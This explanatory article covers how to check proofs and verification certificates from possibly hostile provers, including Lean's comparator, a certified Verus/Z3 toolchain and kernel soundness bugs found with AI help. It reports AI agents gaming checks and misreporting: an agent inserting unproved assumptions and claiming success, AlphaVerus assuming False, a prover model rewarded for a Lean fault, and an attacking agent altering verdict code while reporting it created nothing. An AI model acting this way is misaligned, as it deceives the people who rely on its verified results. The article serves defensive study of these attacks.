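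Producing certificates also slows solvers down, which helps explain why verifiers go without them. On queries from Dafny projects, Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute when it wrote no proofs and 66.5% when it did. For newer Verus projects, the figures were 99.8% and 97.7%. The rates without proofs were likely to be near 100% because developers had already verified all these projects with Z3.

### A system that accepts no verdict without a certificate

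Philipp's study of November 2026 applies this approach to a whole chain of tools. Its threat model covers the AI agents that write the code and proofs (mostly Claude Opus 5.5), the solvers, and the translation into queries. It assumes that any of these may be wrong and that any certificate may be a deliberate fake. It excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine.

For each certificate format, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that if a checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true. Isabelle then generated a reference checker from it. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Reviewers compared the copy with the original, and the system tested the two checkers against each other, but nobody proved that they match. The format for bit-vectors (machine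 integers) and floating-point numbers has only the Isabelle checker.

Verus relies on Z3, so verifying a checker with Verus seems to require trusting Z3. Philipp's agents therefore extended Z3 to write a certificate whenever it answers "unsatisfiable", and ran the checkers on every query that arose while Verus was verifying them. The Isabelle reference checker doesn't depend on Verus or Z3, so this isn't circular.

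The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 *crates* (Rust packages). Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the bit-vector chain handled the other 16. Certification and validation took about as long as Verus's own run. However, 3,533 of the queries came from the code of the three checkers themselves, and the other 17 crates were Philipp's own examples or an agent's test cases. Philipp presents the result as evidence that the format covers the code it was built for, and does not estimate how well it would cover other people's programs.

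A certified query might still not match the AIR program it came from. Another tool, the validator, checks for this by recomputing each formula from the AIR program and comparing it with the text that Verus sent to Z3. The definitions behind the validator failed four of their six independent reviews, although the validator reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, a reviewer found that two parsers split a specially written name differently, which let a false query be both validated and certified. Both parsers now use the same rules for names, and a permanent test compares their results.

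The other large set of results concerns *answer-set programming*, a rule language that analysts can use, for example, to search for attacks on a protocol. In such a search, "no answer exists" may mean "no attack exists", up to some bound. The agents modified the solver clingo to write certificates for claims that no answer exists, that a given answer is valid, or that a given answer is the best one. Both checkers accepted 15,662 certificates, more than a third of them for "no answer exists". Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, and clingo rejected 322 because the certificate format didn't support their options.

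### Faults in existing checkers and solvers

Comparing these checkers with established tools exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers. lrat-check did not confirm that the hints of a final step lead to a contradiction. lrat-trim let a clause containing both a variable and its negation force a value, although such a clause is always true and cannot force one. drat-trim read some numbers in base eight and so mistook one variable for another. Each defect let the checker accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The development version of lrat-trim already contained the missing check. Someone had already proposed a fix for lrat-check, but its maintainers, who also maintain drat-trim, had not answered Philipp's report by November 21.

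Philipp also found defects in five solvers. Z3 miscounted some finite sets and, under two options that are off by default, mishandled some integer divisions. Clasp, which is part of clingo, wrongly dropped alternatives. Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for bit-vectors, confused names that a formula defines side by side. Clasp's maintainers fixed both reported faults within three days, Z3's maintainers fixed two of three, and a newer version of Bitwuzla includes a fix. Boolector is no longer maintained.

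The fifth solver, Sundance, had the most instructive fault because its proofs were valid. An SMT-LIB file can introduce an assumption and later withdraw it. Sundance ignored the withdrawals and refuted a problem that still contained the withdrawn assumptions. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the resulting certificate, which did refute the clauses it came with, but nothing checked that those clauses represented the user's file. For certificates in Philipp's own SMT format, the checker reads the original file with its own parser and accepts a certificate only if every assumption in the refutation is in force at the relevant point in the file. Sundance's developers plan a repair.

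### Planted attacks

Philipp first asked AI agents to deceive the system covertly, but their safety guardrails refused or halted the work. A fixed catalogue of planted defects took their place. None of the 44 defects aimed at LRAT certificates or at the translation into queries got through, including false proofs of kinds that two unverified checkers accept. Of the 17 aimed at the rules of the process, 14 passed. The exercise exposed the six gaps mentioned earlier:

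| Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|
| The guard on frozen specifications watched editing tools but not shell commands | The guard also reads shell commands |
| The scan for hidden assumptions skipped some files that the compiler includes | The scan follows every such inclusion, whatever the file type |
| The same scan examined single lines, so it missed text split across two | It examines whole files |
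| Nothing detected tests that can never fail | A new tool flags seven forms of them |
| No rule required anyone to run the translation validator | The main branch refuses a changed checker without a complete validation report |
| Nothing protected the code that prints the verdict | A hash freezes each file of such code, and checkers run without outside settings |

The repaired system stopped every defect in the catalogue, but the repairs were written for those defects, so the result is weak evidence that the system would stop a new variant.

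The last row of the table relates to an earlier experiment, in which Philipp made small random changes to verified code to test whether Verus would detect them. Of the 492 changed versions that compiled, 396 failed verification. Most of the random changes that passed were harmless, but Philipp also changed the code that prints verdicts by hand in six ways, and all six passed. One of these changes swapped the two calls that end the program, one for acceptance and one for rejection, so the checker printed "verified" on every rejection. It still passed verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that prints it.

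To repair this, the agents added a precondition to the accepting exit, so Verus must prove at the point of the call that the input is unsatisfiable. They also specified that no exit returns, so deleting a call breaks the proof as well. All 23 later changes at this boundary failed verification. But the proof still did not cover the code inside the exit functions. Before the guardrails halted it, one of the attacking agents had altered that code so that a setting outside the program could replace the printed verdict, though the agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

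### What stays trusted

Philipp publishes a list of the components that must still be correct:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers for both sets of checkers.
- Verus's front end and standard library. A separate run certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations, and 87 still rest on Z3's word.
- The parsers that read the input, except two that Verus verified.
- The specifications and their copies in Verus, about 5,100 lines together.
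- The code that prints verdicts.
- For answer-set programs, the step that replaces general rules with their particular instances.
- A few links between the theorems, which Philipp argues for in prose or supports with tests.
- The tools that enforce the process.

No person has read the parsers. The parser for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers has no second version to compare it with. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into it, the agents' tests did not catch 15 of them, including three that would have let false results through. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

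The front end is the largest gap in the chain, and certificates can't close it. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus used for the study, each of which lets an ordinary program verify even though its specification is false. One makes Verus treat two different shift operations as equal. The error happens before the query exists, so Z3 correctly answers "unsatisfiable" and the validator accepts a valid certificate. Philipp's results stand because the checkers' own code avoids the affected constructs and the Isabelle checkers don't use Verus, but a hostile author could use those constructs. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives the first soundness proof for a significant subset of Verus. Such a proof can show that the rules are right, but the program that applies them to Rust code must also be correct.

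## How to check a proof file that may be hostile

The argument for trusting a sound kernel assumes that the kernel receives a certificate, which is plain data. A prover who works in Lean usually sends source files instead. These contain definitions, statements and *tactics*, small programs that Lean must run to construct the proof before the kernel can check it. The prover can also write new tactics and notation, so anyone who builds the project runs the prover's code.

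That code can do whatever the user's account can do. In Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Niels Voss pointed out that a Lean file could carry a virus that alters the installed copy of Lean to make it always accept certain proofs.

Jason Rute's own example in that discussion needs no virus. A file can redefine the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, then present a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0, with a valid proof, because 1 × 0 = 0. The kernel correctly checks a true statement, but a reader mistakes it for a different one. A hostile author could do the same to the specification for the larger of two numbers by redefining "≥" as a relation that holds between any two numbers. The sabotaged program would then meet the specification, since it always returns one of its inputs.

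A receiver therefore needs a way to confirm that the kernel checked the intended statement.

### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking, each of which catches problems that the previous one misses.

In the editor, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. Building the project without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. The ticks guard against unfinished proofs and against bugs in tactics written in good faith, since the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. They don't cover the results that the proof relies on, so they still appear if it uses a lemma that somebody left unproved in another file.

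Listing the axioms exposes that lemma. When an author skips a proof with the command `sorry`, Lean fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can stand in for a proof of anything. The command `#print axioms` traces a theorem back through every result it uses and prints the axioms it finds. A finished proof should use no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, asks for this list and for a project that builds. If the statement isn't already in Mathlib, it also asks for a Lean expert to confirm that the statement means what its author claims.

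Both of these checks run in the same Lean session as the author's code, which can add a theorem to Lean's *environment*, the record of everything defined and proved so far, without passing it through the kernel. lean4checker replays the proofs through the kernel from the compiled `.olean` files that Lean writes to disk during a build. It also catches accidental errors in how Lean keeps this record, for example when it processes several proofs at once.

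However, lean4checker assumes that the compiled files are well formed, and an attacker can craft one that isn't. It also can't detect that a plus sign has changed meaning. Rute's false sum passes the build, the axiom list and lean4checker. James Hanson wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, that lean4checker is "really only good for catching basic environment hacking".

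The strictest level of checking uses a tool called comparator, which Lean's developers recommend whenever a proof may be malicious. Unlike the other three levels, it requires the receiver to write the theorem statement independently of the prover.

### How comparator works

Henrik Böving developed comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, to judge competitions in which AI models prove theorems. Comparator is now part of Lean's standard build tool, and Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses it to verify submissions. In Rute's *FRO's new verifier* (2025), Böving explained that the receiver's file is trusted, while the prover's file may be "arbitrarily evil". The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes the steps.

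1. The receiver writes a *challenge statement*, a file that contains the theorem to be proved, the definitions it needs, and a placeholder where the proof would go. A configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms. The prover can edit neither file. It submits a solution file, which repeats the theorem and adds a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a *sandbox*, which restricts what the running code can reach. The code can use the system's programs but can't change them. It can't see users' home directories, and it can write only to the project's build folder. It has no network access, except while the build tool fetches the project's dependencies.
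3. Also in the sandbox, a separate program exports the compiled results as text containing every definition, statement and proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator reads both texts. It compares the theorem's statement, every definition used in the statement, and every definition used in those, and it always includes the basic ones that the kernel treats specially.
5. It searches the solution's proof, and everything the proof relies on, for axioms that the receiver didn't permit.
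6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel. An option called `--paranoid`, which receivers should always use against a malicious prover, also requires acceptance by the other checkers that come with Lean.

If every step succeeds, comparator guarantees that each theorem named in the configuration has the same statement as in the challenge, that its proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel has accepted that proof.

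Rute's false sum fails at step 4 because the two files define addition differently. At step 6, the kernel checks any theorem that bypassed it during the build. Step 4 compares statements symbol by symbol, so comparator may also reject an honest solution if its imports lead Lean to express the same statement in a different but equivalent form. If a challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, someone must also inspect that definition.

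Comparator reads proofs from a text export, even though the compiled files already contain them, because loading a compiled file is unsafe. Lean maps an `.olean` file straight into memory and follows the memory addresses stored inside it without checking them. An attacker could craft a file that takes control of any program that loads it, and that program could then print "accepted" regardless of the kernel's result. Comparator therefore leaves the loading to the export program, which runs as a separate process. An attacker who takes over the export program can at worst make it write misleading text, which does no harm because comparator treats the text as untrusted.

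Comparator runs the kernel inside its own process. The rationale on Reservoir's page is that the worst remaining attack is a proof that the kernel wrongly accepts, and such a proof would work just as well against a kernel in a separate process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes several kernel soundness bugs that the release fixed. An attacker could exploit some of them only from code running in the same process as the kernel, so they never affected comparator's users. Others could still be exploited after the proof was exported, and only additional checkers protected against them.

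### What comparator assumes

The Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, the chapter on Lean's build tool, gives seven assumptions behind the guarantees:

- The challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy.
- So are the project's build configuration and the dependencies it names.
- The build starts clean, with no compiled files left from earlier.
- The sandbox is available, which limits safe use to Linux.
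- Comparator runs under an ordinary user account, without administrator's rights.
- No soundness bug makes all the kernels in use accept the same false proof.
- The solution doesn't exploit an unknown flaw in other software or in the hardware.

The manual's chapter on validating proofs adds that Lean's logic and comparator's own code must be sound.

The standalone version of comparator used a sandbox called landrun, which had a known vulnerability. Comparator's instructions add a restriction to block that vulnerability, which the developers expected Linux 7.1 to fix. Users can also turn off the current sandbox with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`, which gives the prover's code all of the user's permissions.

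Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that a clean start protects only against very sophisticated hacking, which he thought was beyond current AI and almost all Lean users. Chris Henson couldn't see why anyone would hesitate to do it, since one can simply delete the build folder. Rute's December 2025 estimate is harder to rely on now, because an OpenAI model helped find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel seven months later. Deleting the folder may not be enough, because hostile code that has already run outside a sandbox may have changed the challenge file or Lean itself. A receiver is safer using a machine that has never built the prover's files.

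For more isolation, the receiver can build and export the solution on a separate virtual machine and give comparator only the exported text. Someone else can do the export, which helps when the receiver lacks the computing power to build a large proof. That person need not be trustworthy, because a false export of the solution will fail the same checks as a false proof. But the receiver should export the challenge personally, because comparator takes whatever that export contains as the statement to be proved.

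### Agents that assume what they cannot prove

Adding an unproved assumption is an easy way to make a failing proof pass. Philipp's threat model draws on a case he reported in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), in which AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. One program was ML-KEM, a standard method of exchanging encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. In the first attempt, the agent couldn't prove some required properties, so it inserted a command that makes the verifier accept a fact without proof, and reported success.

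A person reviewing the code noticed this, and Philipp added a rule against this use of the command to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command that way but began marking many parts of the program as excluded from proof. An automatic ban on exclusions wouldn't work because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. Enforcing the rule therefore still depended on the instructions and on human review.

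Philipp's later system replaces this rule with a list of the assumptions and exclusions in each program's proof, with a reason for each one. A tool rejects the program if the list and the code differ. He also cites two academic projects that generate proofs for Rust programs. In AlphaVerus, the model learned to satisfy the verifier by assuming False. In AutoVerus, a filter rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

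In Lean, a theorem's axiom list includes every axiom its proof depends on, even one the author has hidden several files away. Voss noted that the author's code can change what `#print axioms` displays. Comparator avoids this by computing the list from the exported proof, outside the session where that code runs.

### The DeepSeek proofs that Lean never stored

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model for proving theorems in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, an easier collection. DeepSeek trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for each success. The reward was 1 for a proof that passed verification and 0 otherwise. All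 the tests used Lean 4.9.0, which was then most of a year old.

Lean users began reading the paper at once, and Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) records what they found. Wang Jingting noticed that both proofs in an appendix used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful lemma, and proved almost nothing else. Rute added that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Another group's checking server classified the first proof as incomplete, and Pietro Monticone found both incomplete in Lean 4.9.0. InfoQ (2025) reported a similar warning from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI.

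In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025), Thomas Zhu traced the fault. When the search command found no lemma that finished the proof, it left a placeholder without logging the message that should accompany one. The faulty proofs also contained a second, unrelated error. Lean didn't report that error because it involved a placeholder, and an earlier message should already have covered the problem. Lean then stopped processing the theorem before storing it. The user saw no error or warning, but the theorem didn't exist.

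In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), Rute went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run, and Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, tried one more:

| Check | Result for the faulty proofs |
|---|---|
| Building the project | No errors |
| Replaying stored proofs with lean4checker | No errors, because Lean had stored nothing to replay |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | An error saying that the theorem doesn't exist |
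| Comparing with a reference file, using a tool for marking students' work | "Declaration not found in submission" |

The missing check was therefore a simple one: after the build, does the theorem exist? Morrison classed the fault as a bug in Lean's user interface and not as a soundness bug, since nobody could use the absent theorem to prove anything else. She also thought that anyone who runs an automatic pipeline should make this check themselves. Lean 4.13 had already removed the fault in the form that DeepSeek's model met. Zhu then found a variant in the version current at the time, and the developers repaired it for Lean 4.20. Comparator makes the check as a matter of course, because it looks for each named theorem in the exported text. (The flawed Putnam proof described earlier, from the smaller version of the same model, was a different case, because Lean had stored that theorem.)

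Few of DeepSeek's results depended on the fault. Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one in MiniF2F and two for Putnam problems, and expected the MiniF2F score to fall by one solution at most. *ProofGate*, an audit published in 2026, examined 635 released MiniF2F proofs by DeepSeek's model and another called Kimina-Prover, and found no placeholders. Readers had found one bad MiniF2F proof, so either DeepSeek had changed the released set or the audit missed it.

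How the model came to write such proofs matters more than their number. Over a very large number of attempts, some happened to trigger the fault and earned the same reward as real proofs, so training made similar attempts more likely. This explanation doesn't require that the model meant to deceive. Other checks in use at the time had the same weakness. In Rute's *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (2025), Yury Kudryashov explained that Mathlib had no automatic check of axioms and relied on Lean's warnings and on human reviewers. He said this worked well as long as nobody was trying to fool them. Kevin Buzzard added that Mathlib's tests would have stopped these particular proofs, because the tests reject any file that still contains a search command of this kind.

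One remedy is to use the strictest available checker during training as well as afterwards, but speed is an obstacle. Böving reported in October 2025 that comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem, and he guessed that training would need an answer within about a second. Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive graphics processors stand idle while the checker works, and asked for a faster mode that would accept Mathlib's stored proofs without rechecking them. Böving didn't want one in the official tool, because "comparator accepted it" would then have more than one meaning. Rute agreed about the official tool but warned that without a fast alternative, developers would train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's outer layers without noticing. A model's success rate in training is therefore poor evidence about any particular proof, and the receiver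 has to run the proof through the strict checker on arrival.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The kernel can carry out long calculations in a proof by applying definitions one at a time, but that is slow. Szeider's work on points in the plane, described earlier, used Lean's faster alternative, *native evaluation*, which runs the calculation as compiled code and records the result as an extra axiom. Such a proof depends on Lean's compiler and on many hand-written implementations in Lean's library, which replace the definitions of certain functions in compiled programs to make them faster. Nobody has proved that each replacement matches the function's logical definition.

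In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition, while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The function, described in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled version returned the whole string. One could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and by native evaluation that it wasn't. From that contradiction Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's genuine formal proof.

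The editor showed its blue ticks beside the short version. The problem was visible in the axiom list, which contained a fourth axiom that native evaluation had added. The kernel had worked correctly, since the theorem does follow from the four axioms, one of which is false. The compiled function did not check for positions outside the string. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report, and five days after the report they made the compiled function match its definition. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 has the fault.

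The fourth entry was easy to interpret because of a change earlier that year. Until then, all uses of native evaluation appeared in the list under the same general axioms, so a reader couldn't tell how many calculations in a proof were taken on trust, or which ones. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each calculation would get its own axiom, named after the theorem and the tactic that used it. A reader can click the name to find where the calculation is used in the proof.

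Native evaluation has legitimate uses besides Szeider's. Philipp mentions a project to verify cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library that includes native evaluation in its trusted base. Lean's developers consider it generally trustworthy when an honest tactic uses it for one specific purpose. But a hostile prover chooses which calculation to run, and can search the library for another function whose two versions disagree. A receiver who expects hostility should leave these axioms off the permitted list and ask for a proof in which the kernel performs every calculation, even if checking takes much longer.

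## Errors in the kernel and what AI systems have found there

A receiver who runs comparator on a clean machine and permits only the standard axioms still relies on the kernel's code, an ordinary program that has contained soundness bugs. In 2026, people working with AI models found several of these bugs in Rocq and Lean.

### Why an adversary makes a rare bug important

If only one ordinary Lean declaration in a billion triggered a particular soundness bug, a library with as many theorems as Mathlib would have about a 1 in 3,750 chance of containing such a declaration. Mathematicians could use the kernel for a lifetime without being misled, and would be right to treat the bug as a curiosity.

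An adversary reads the kernel's source code to find a declaration that the code mishandles, and writes that declaration rather than choosing one at random. It can then use the resulting contradiction to certify any program it submits, whether the kernel's error is a trivial oversight or a wrong rule of logic.

The search is also easy to automate. Anyone can download the kernel and try inputs in private, and each attempt has a clear result, since the kernel either accepts a proof of False or doesn't. An AI model can therefore make thousands of attempts without a person judging any of them. Defenders can run the same search and fix the bugs they find for everyone who upgrades, but an adversary needs only one bug that they missed.

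### A search for contradictions in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin ran such a search with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. With hints from experts and about 72 hours of compute, the model produced seven proofs of False that Rocq accepted. It found none that Lean's official kernel accepted, but it found some that unofficial checkers for Lean accepted.

The seven proofs are solid evidence, because anyone can run them through the same version of Rocq and check that it accepts them. The lack of a result for Lean's kernel is much weaker evidence, because it means only that one model didn't find a bug in a limited search. The experiment also doesn't show that Lean's kernel is sounder than Rocq's, because the hints for Rocq were more precise, and a model with more precise hints will probably find more bugs.

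Between July and mid-September 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the official kernel and the code around it. People had found at least five of them with the help of AI.

### A missing check on temporary assumptions

The first of the five was the bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In the certificates shown earlier, a line that depends on the assumption x > y is valid only inside the block that starts with that assumption. Lean's kernel needs a similar rule for *free variables*, which stand for objects or assumptions introduced temporarily during an argument. A finished declaration must not contain any, because nothing outside the argument gives them a meaning.

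The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* declarations, whose contents it never unfolds after accepting them. Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, adds the same check for opaque declarations.

According to The Lean Language Reference, a hostile program could use the gap to obtain a proof of False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept invalid proofs. Comparator keeps the prover's code out of that process, so the gap did not put its users at risk.

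### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator gave no protection against the next bug, which became public three days later.

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. The same step is then applied to each result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that the procedure reaches 1 from every starting number.

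De Moura (2026) recounts the events in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers proposed a repair one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out with the repair the same day.

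The error was in the kernel's treatment of *inductive types*. A user defines an inductive type by listing its *constructors*, the ways to build its members. For example, a list is either empty or an element followed by a list. A user can also define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This type is *nested*, because trees appear in their own definition inside another inductive type, the list.

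The kernel has to generate an induction rule for every inductive type, and nesting makes that awkward. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that Lean's kernel temporarily turns a nested definition into several types that refer to one another. For trees, it makes an auxiliary copy of the list type that can hold only trees, which gives two types, trees and lists of trees, with no nesting.

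A list type has a *parameter*, the type of its elements, which appears in its constructors. Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which appears in none of their constructors. Programmers use phantom parameters as labels, for instance to mark one number as metres and another as feet when the computer stores both the same way.

When the kernel made its auxiliary copy of a type, it copied the constructors. A phantom parameter appears in none of them, so the argument the prover had supplied for it was missing from the copy. The kernel then checked the copy but not the missing argument, so a prover could supply an expression of the wrong type and use it to prove False. The repaired kernel also checks arguments to phantom parameters.

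Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered this bug, because Lean's *front end*, the part that reads source code, checks these arguments before it passes a definition to the kernel. Only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could avoid that check. But the front end is outside the trusted base, and a hostile prover has no reason to use it.

De Moura classes the fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. Lean's rules already forbade the bad argument, but the kernel's code failed to enforce them. The only assumption behind the guarantee that failed was that the kernel's code applies its rules correctly.

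### Why comparator did not help

*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the repair, warns that a prover could exploit the bug even against a receiver who used comparator. The false proof can have the right statement and use no extra axioms. The malformed type inside the proof is plain data, so it remains in the exported text, and when comparator runs the kernel on that text, the kernel wrongly accepts the type.

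A second kernel with different code can catch such a proof. The main independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated error.

Experts examined the Collatz proof because the theorem was famous. A certificate that an obscure packet filter obeys its safety policy would not attract that attention. If a hostile author had used the same bug to certify a harmful filter, the receiver would have seen the certificate accepted as usual.

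A repair also does not undo what the old kernel accepted. A receiver who had relied on a stranger's certificate before July 28 had to recheck it with the new version. That is simple if the receiver has kept the file, but a harmful program may have been running in the meantime. It is therefore worth recording which kernel version accepted each certificate and rechecking them all after a soundness repair.

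### More repairs in August

Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, made twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including the two July fixes. According to The Lean Language Reference, five of the twelve fix soundness bugs and another fixes a possible one. The rest mostly add precautions. Two of the five bugs, the one with phantom parameters and one involving *universe levels*, exposed comparator's users.

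Lean arranges its types in levels because a type of all types would lead to a contradiction. The lowest level, Prop, contains the propositions and has special restrictions. A level can be a formula with variables, and the kernel did not detect that some of these formulas may simplify to Prop. The repaired kernel includes the missing check for this possibility.

Another bug came from a clash of names. The kernel uses names containing `_nested` for its auxiliary copies of types, but nothing stopped a prover from using such a name for its own definitions. The kernel now rejects these names. Comparator's users were not exposed to this bug.

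The release also made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. For example, it now checks the types of temporary variables earlier. Such changes may stop an error that nobody has found yet.

### Three flaws found with OpenAI's internal models

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to obtain a proof of False, which he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared in Lean 4.33.1 on August 21. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes to the next full release, explains that all three flaws can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only compile their own work.

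#### A stored answer that depended on earlier questions

To check a proof, the kernel must often decide whether two expressions are equal by calculation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test is sound, so a "yes" is always correct, but incomplete, so it may return "no" for expressions that are equal. The test can therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c.

To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons by putting equal expressions into groups. Once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, all three were in one group, so it also treated a and c as equal. They really are equal, but the kernel's result now depended on the order of the comparisons. If it compared a and c before the other two pairs, the result could be "no" instead of "yes".

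The input that OpenAI's models produced exploited this inconsistency when the kernel generated a *recursor*, Lean's general rule for induction and recursion on an inductive type. A recursor has a type, which specifies what the user must supply and what the recursor returns, and computation rules, which determine how it runs. For natural numbers, the step from each number to the next receives an *induction hypothesis*, a proof of the claim for the smaller number. The crafted input made the kernel build a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, which made it possible to prove False.

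The kernel did not guarantee that the same comparison would always give the same result. It now stores each result under the exact pair of expressions compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the result.

The developers also added a check on recursors. According to *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel had installed the recursors it generated without rechecking them. It now checks each recursor's type and confirms that running a computation rule gives a result of the expected type. Checking only that the result has some type would miss a rule that fails to pass on an induction hypothesis. The result would then be a function that takes the hypothesis as an argument, which is well typed but doesn't have the expected type.

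An OpenAI agent developed two different exploits from the flaw. Nanoda rejected both.

#### A proof mistaken for ordinary data

The second flaw was in how the kernel enforced *proof irrelevance*, the principle in Lean's logic that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. This principle requires restricting what one can extract from a proof.

The proposition "there is an even number greater than 3" can be proved by giving 4 as an example or by giving 6. By proof irrelevance the two proofs are equal, so a function must return the same result for both. If a function could extract the example from a proof, it would return 4 for one and 6 for the other, so 4 would equal 6.

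The kernel must therefore check whether an object is a proof before it lets anyone extract a component from it. It did this by calculating the level of the object's type. If the level was Prop, the object was a proof and the restriction applied. But sometimes the calculation stopped at an expression that wasn't a level. The kernel then treated the object as ordinary data and skipped the restriction, so a prover could extract data from a proof and derive False.

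The kernel had not checked that the calculation ended in a level. It now checks this and rejects the expression if the check fails. The developers found a copy of the old test in the code for inductive types and repaired that too. Nanoda also accepted the false proof in this case.

The old code had treated an undecided case as permission. A kernel is safer if it rejects whatever it can't settle.

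#### A counter that overflowed

The third flaw involved memory management, not logic. A running Lean program relies on software called the *runtime* to manage its memory. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero.

The reference counter had 32 bits, so it could hold about 4.3 billion different values. If the count exceeded that limit, it wrapped around and no longer matched the real number of references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted input could cause this overflow and make the runtime free an object that the kernel was still using. The kernel might then read other data in its place, and an attacker could extend the error into a proof of False.

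No code had checked whether a counter was full. The runtime now freezes any object whose counter overflows and never frees it. This may waste some memory, but the object stays intact for as long as the kernel uses it.

The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits relied on a faulty string function that was also part of the runtime, but an extra axiom revealed the fault. A flaw that corrupts the kernel's own memory may leave no such evidence.

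The August and September releases added several precautions besides these repairs:

| What was possible before | What the developers added |
|---|---|
| A definition could refer to the type being defined with the wrong parameters, in places that escaped the kernel's checks | The kernel rejects such definitions |
| A short proof could make the kernel calculate a number that filled many gigabytes | The kernel refuses numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit |
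| Developers could build Lean with old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, whose bugs could lead to unsound results | The build fails with any version of GMP before 6.3.0, unless the developer overrides the check |

The old GMP versions were a practical concern because the official portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. Lean's developers did not write GMP, but the official kernel used it for arithmetic, so it was part of the trusted computing base.

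### What the repairs say about the remaining risk

On October 15, De Moura (2026) acknowledged in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. Lean 4.35.0 therefore includes a new command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. The release also includes four additional kernels. The command's strictest mode runs all four, together with a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory is corrupted instead of continuing to a wrong result. This design is aimed at faults like the overflowing counter.

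Nobody knows how many soundness bugs remain. The repairs make the kernel safer against known attacks, but finding eight bugs in about two months is a reason to expect more. If stronger models searched the repaired kernel for a long time and found nothing, that would be better evidence of its soundness than any yet available, though still not a proof.

The bugs have also affected how people read claims about AI mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes two opposite reactions. Some people think the papers with Lean code must be correct, while others think the code shows very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI models look for shortcuts.

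The post rejects both views. It argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that people must first run certain tests on AI-generated code, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

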